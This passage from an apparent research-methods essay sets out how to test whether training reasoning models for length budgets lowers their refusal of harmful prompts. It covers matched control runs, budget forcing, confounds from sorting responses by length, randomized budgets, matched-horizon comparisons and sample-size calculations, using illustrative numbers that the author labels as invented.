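Qwen3-8B would be a good starting model because it refuses often enough for a drop in refusals to be visible. The researcher trains two copies on the same mathematics problems in the same order, with the same context limit and number of steps. The budget-trained model gets a reward with the length term, and the control gets the same reward with *α* set to 0.

I'd keep the instruction "Think for N tokens." in the control's training prompts but not reward the control for following it. The two runs then differ only in their reward, and we can later test both models on identical prompts because both saw the instruction in training.

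After the same 700 steps, the budget-trained model may have changed more than the control, because the length term keeps adjusting it even on problems from which the control learns nothing. Researchers can check this by measuring each model's KL divergence from the starting model on ordinary prompts. If they save checkpoints of both models during training, they can also compare the two at equal divergence.

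### Getting each model to reason at several lengths

The budget-trained model follows the length requested in the prompt, but the other two will mostly ignore it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's traces on word problems grew only from 433 to 735 tokens when the requested length rose from 256 to 1,024.

The researcher therefore has to shorten those traces with budget forcing. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and video, has the model write one trace of up to 2,048 tokens without seeing any budget. It then cuts that trace after 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and records the answer at each cut. All the versions come from one trace, so they differ only in where it stops.

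These experiments need more than two length budgets. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several length-control methods on several base models and finds that accuracy in mathematics and programming peaks at an intermediate length. If refusal rates follow a similar curve, a budget below the peak and one above it could give the same rate, and length would appear to have no effect.

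### A worked example

Suppose the experiment produces these safe-response rates. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Trace length | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Usual | 70% |
| Matched control run | Usual | 62% |
| Budget-trained model | Same as the control's | 61% |
| Budget-trained model | Short | 57% |

The total fall is 13 points, and it splits into three steps:

70 − 57 = (70 − 62) + (62 − 61) + (61 − 57) = 8 + 1 + 4

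The extra training accounts for 8 points of the fall, the length objective for 1, and shorter reasoning for 4. Comparing only the first and last rows and attributing the whole 13-point fall to shorter reasoning would overstate its effect more than threefold.

For the third row, asking for the control's average length may not produce it, because L1 misses its targets by a wide margin outside mathematics. The researcher can try several requested lengths on a separate set of harmful prompts and pick the one that gives the right average. The first two rows also need traces of similar length, because ordinary mathematics training can shorten or lengthen them by itself, as happened in Arora and Zanette's control runs. If the length of the control's traces has changed, the 8 points include some effect of length.

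Now suppose the researcher also cuts the control's traces to the short length, and its rate falls to 60%.

| | Usual length | Short | Loss from shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Budget-trained model | 61% | 57% | 4 points |
| Gap between models | 1 point | 3 points | |

Shortening the reasoning worsens the budget-trained model's rate by 4 points and the control's by 2. Because of this difference, which statisticians call an interaction, the split between the length objective and shorter reasoning depends on the order of comparison. Switching from the control to the budget-trained model and then shortening attributes 1 point to the length objective and 4 to shorter reasoning. Shortening the control and then switching models attributes 3 points to the length objective and 2 to shorter reasoning. Both orders add up to 5 points, and neither is more correct. Averaging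 them gives 2 points for the length objective and 3 for shorter reasoning, but publishing all the rates is more informative.

The interaction could mean that the length reward trained the model to drop a safety check when the budget is tight. It could also come from the method, since the control's short traces are cut off midway while the budget-trained model's are written to be complete. Cutting the budget-trained model's longer traces at the same point would help distinguish these explanations, because both models would then have interrupted traces. If the gap shrank back to about 1 point, the problem would lie in how the model reasons when asked to be brief.

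### Why sorting responses by length misleads

A decision to refuse can itself shorten the trace, because a refusal needs less planning than a harmful answer. The classifier that Ri and colleagues trained on the first token makes it at least plausible that models decide this early. Comparing the refusal rates of short and long traces among existing responses therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length, though it would take much less work than generating new responses.

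In another invented example, a model gives 600 refusals and 400 harmful answers. Whether it refuses is always settled before it writes anything, so trace length has no effect on safety. Traces are under 400 tokens for 80% of the refusals and 25% of the harmful answers.

| Trace length | Refusals | Harmful answers | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 400 tokens | 480 | 100 | 83% |
| 400 tokens or more | 120 | 300 | 29% |

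Short reasoning looks 54 points safer here. In L1-Exact, it could instead look less safe, because a brief refusal leaves more of the shared budget for the trace. Sorting traces by length could therefore make short ones look safer in one model and less safe in another, even if length doesn't affect safety in either.

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly solves only part of this problem. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studies how reasoning changes the way models interpret "some" and "or". It draws eight traces for each item and groups them by length, which prevents difficult items from filling the long group. But if a model refuses a harmful request in four of eight attempts, those four traces may be short because they are refusals.

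A regression on the number of tokens used has the same weakness, as does the reweighting by length described earlier. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tests models for cognitive biases, relates each model's bias to the logarithm of the tokens it used instead of to the requested ceiling. This was reasonable because GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens whether the ceiling was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192. In a study of refusals, though, the same regression would bring back the problem in the table above.

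### Randomizing the requested budget

A better approach is to choose the budget at random before the model writes anything, so that the model's decision to refuse can't influence the budget. With enough computing time, the researcher can test every prompt at every budget.

The analysis then has to group responses by the budget in the prompt, including the responses that missed it. Refusals are probably more likely than other responses to fall short of a 3,600-token request, so dropping responses that missed the budget would remove safe responses from the long group.

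The results also allow an estimate of the effect per token. Suppose requests for 512 tokens produce traces averaging 480 tokens and 57% safe responses, while requests for 2,048 produce traces averaging 900 tokens and 61% safe responses. The safe-response rate then rises by about one percentage point for every 105 extra tokens. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, which is valid only if the request affects safety solely through the length of the trace, and there are several other ways the request could affect safety.

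**A length budget may also change the answer.** LCPO's budget includes the answer, so a tight one can reduce a full set of harmful instructions to a vague paragraph that a judge labels safe. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, limits only the trace and gives the average answer length at each limit. A safety study could likewise measure trace and answer length separately and check whether harmful answers get shorter as the budget falls.

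**A token cap can cut off a response before it is finished.** In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), which tests small models on auction bidding, a cap of 1,024 tokens cut off between 70% and 87% of the traces from four of the models. A cap of 4,096 cut off almost none, apart from 6.8% for one model. Comparing those two caps therefore mostly compares interrupted reasoning with finished reasoning. *MedPsy* reports the share of traces that hit each limit. For one Qwen model, that share was 99% at 300 tokens and still more than half at 1,500.

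**The wording may matter.** A budget request adds a sentence and a number to a harmful prompt, and the sentence could affect the response even if the trace stays the same length. *S1Arena-MM* measured the effect of a small prompt change in some models, whose prompts with thinking on and off differ by only a line or a flag. Given the thinking-on prompt and an empty trace, these models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate than with thinking off, although neither condition included any reasoning.

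A neutral sentence containing a number can test whether the number alone has an effect. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told Qwen3-14B "The control number for this problem is 512" and added that the number was not a token budget. With a stop at 512 tokens, accuracy rose by 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to +1.8), so the number alone had little or no effect on accuracy. The median trace was slightly shorter, at 1,020 tokens instead of 1,083. *Entertain, then Cancel* also uses a neutral sentence, with exactly as many tokens as the sentence under test.

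Budget-trained models have learned to react to numbers at the end of a prompt, so the researcher should also check whether raising the number in the neutral sentence makes the model's traces longer. If it does, the sentence isn't neutral for that model and the researcher needs a different one.

### Comparing traces at the same point

A model that refuses more often at a low budget might reason differently from the start, or it might just reach the end of its reasoning sooner. In August 2026, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba developed a way to distinguish these possibilities, which they call a matched-horizon comparison. They used it to study accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not safety.

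The method takes two runs on the same question, for example one with a concise instruction and one without, and stops both at the same number of tokens, called the horizon. If a run has already finished, the software keeps its answer. Otherwise, the software ends the reasoning and records the answer the model would give at that point. The researchers then sort the pairs by which runs had finished.

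Here is their result for Qwen3-14B at 512 tokens, when they told it to reason concisely and reach a usable answer quickly:

| State of the two runs at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Gain from the instruction, in points | Contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finished | 61.9% | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| Only the concise run finished | 17.8% | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Only the ordinary run finished | 1.7% | −7.5 | −0.1 |
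| Both finished | 18.7% | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The contributions add up to a gain of 3.8 points. Some of it came from finishing earlier, but most came from pairs in which both runs were still going, so the instruction had also changed the unfinished reasoning. (Part of the 4.0-point gain came from having the instruction still in the prompt at answer time. With the ordinary prompt at that stage, it was 2.7 points.)

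The paper's main results are less favorable to the idea that a length control improves reasoning. Stating a token limit in the prompt shortened Qwen3-14B's traces by 12% to 17%, but accuracy at matched horizons barely changed, and not in a consistent direction. For gpt-oss, answers from finished low- and medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort answers at the same length. At a fixed stop of 512 tokens, most of the lower settings' advantage came from runs that had finished when high-effort runs had not. High-effort runs could still be more accurate when allowed to finish.

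Unfinished runs are a selected group, so it would be wrong to look only at them. On hard science questions, 77% of Qwen3-14B's runs were unfinished at 2,048 tokens, and their accuracy was 44.1%. At 8,192 tokens, only 19% were unfinished, and their accuracy was 29.7%. Over the same range, accuracy across all the questions rose from 53.5% to 59.1%. Accuracy fell among the unfinished runs because the questions the model could finish quickly had dropped out of the group, not because the model was getting worse. With harmful prompts, quick refusals might drop out in the same way and leave a group that looks increasingly dangerous.

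Carlon and colleagues point out that their tasks include no safety constraint. Their method would need some changes to study refusals. Refusals have no answer letter to read off, so the model has to write a full response from each cut trace, and a judge has to label it. One version of the closing text in the paper, based on Qwen's own procedure, makes the model write "I have to give the solution" before it answers, which could easily push it toward helping with a harmful request. A bare end-of-reasoning marker, which the researchers also tested, seems safer.

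With those changes, a researcher could cut off the reasoning of the control and the budget-trained model at 100, 200 and 400 tokens. If the budget-trained model is less likely to refuse at 100 tokens, when both models are still reasoning, its reasoning differs from the beginning, and its shorter total length can't fully explain the lower refusal rate.

### Checking that the lengths really differ

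All of this assumes that the budgets produced different amounts of reasoning, which may not happen even in a current commercial model with a working budget setting. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 thinking budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens to write control programs for simulated robots.

| Budget | Median thinking per session | Median thinking per turn | Success at first attempt |
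|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 17,800 tokens | 420 tokens | 41% |
| 4,000 tokens | 18,600 tokens | 387 tokens | 57% |

The session figures are for writing the first program. The budget capped each request separately, and a typical request was far below either cap. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the two settings, and a third without a budget, as repeated samples of one model. Without the token counts, the 16-point rise in success when the budget was cut to an eighth could have been mistaken for an effect of the cut.

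This problem is especially likely with refusals, since Qwen3-8B's average trace on HarmBench was far shorter than either cap. A study should publish the distribution of actual trace lengths on the harmful prompts at every budget. If two budgets produce the same distribution, equal refusal rates provide no evidence about the effect of length.

### What to measure

The prompts should include direct requests, jailbreaks, requests whose harm is scattered through a long text, and harmless requests that sound harmful. The experiments should report a separate over-refusal rate for each combination of model and length.

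Researchers should sort the responses into refusals, harmful answers, harmless but useless answers, and unfinished responses, rather than rely on the safe-response rate alone.

The judge should not be a model that supplied a training reward, as Llama Guard 3 did for SL1. If the aim is to compare answers, the judge should receive only the final answer. Having people check a sample from every model and length would show whether the judge makes more errors in some conditions than in others.

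### How many prompts

To detect a difference *δ* between two rates near *p*, with different prompts for each, an experiment needs about

*n* = 7.84 · 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

prompts per arm. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the 4-point loss in the worked example, with rates near 60%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0016, or about 2,350 prompts per arm. HarmBench has 400. By the same formula, 400 prompts can reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, roughly the loss that Zeng and colleagues found in L1 on Qwen3-8B.

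Errors by the judge increase the number of prompts needed. At the error rates in the earlier audit of Llama Guard, a real difference of 4 points would appear as about 3.2 points, which takes about 3,700 prompts per arm to detect.

Giving both arms the same prompts helps a lot. What matters then is *s*, the share of prompts on which the two responses get different labels:

*n* = 7.84 · (*s* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

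If 10% of prompts switch from safe to unsafe and 6% switch the other way, *s* is 0.16 and the experiment needs about 780 prompts. If only 7% and 3% switch, it needs about 480. The reduction in sample size is greater when the two arms respond more similarly, so it should be largest for one model at two budgets and smaller for two separately trained models.

Sampling several responses per prompt reduces the noise further. Carlon and colleagues ran 500 questions eight times under each instruction, with matched random seeds, and the 95% interval for the 3.8-point gain was about ±1.8 points. One unpaired run of 500 questions would have given an interval of about ±6 points.

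The interaction is much harder to measure because it combines errors from four rates. Detecting the invented 2-point interaction without pairing would take about 18,800 prompts in each of the four conditions. In most studies, researchers should probably report the four rates and say that they can't tell whether the interaction is real.

### How many training runs

Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. If someone retrained the control with a different random seed, it might refuse 59% or 65% of the time instead of 62%. Nobody seems to have published how much refusal rates vary between repeated runs of LCPO, but small choices in how a model is made can have large effects. Zeng and colleagues tested five merged models on one base, made with different merging formulas, and found safe-response rates from 62.0% to 75.2%.

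If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, detecting a 4-point difference between the control and the budget-trained model would take about nine runs of each, even with unlimited prompts. Three runs of each could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, one run of each would be enough in principle, but a researcher would have to train several pairs to estimate the standard deviation.

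Even when an experiment compares budgets within one trained model, repeating the training twice would show whether the budget's effect comes from the method or is specific to that model. I'd rather see three pairs of runs with 800 shared prompts than one pair with 5,000.

### A first control that already exists

Aggarwal and Welleck have already trained a control with 1.5 billion parameters, their 4K model. They describe it as a fair comparison for L1, and it could also serve as a first control for refusals. I found no published safety test of it, although my search was not exhaustive.

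It's an imperfect control because the number of training steps is unknown and its starting model already gave few safe responses. Detecting a loss proportionally as large as the one on Qwen3-8B would take about 2,450 prompts per arm in an unpaired comparison.

A pilot with this model would still be worth running before anyone pays for several 8-billion-parameter training runs. It could show whether L1 can match the control's trace length on harmful requests, whether a neutral number leaves L1's traces unchanged, and whether L1 starts its traces differently. None of these checks depends on a high refusal rate, and they need only a few hundred prompts.
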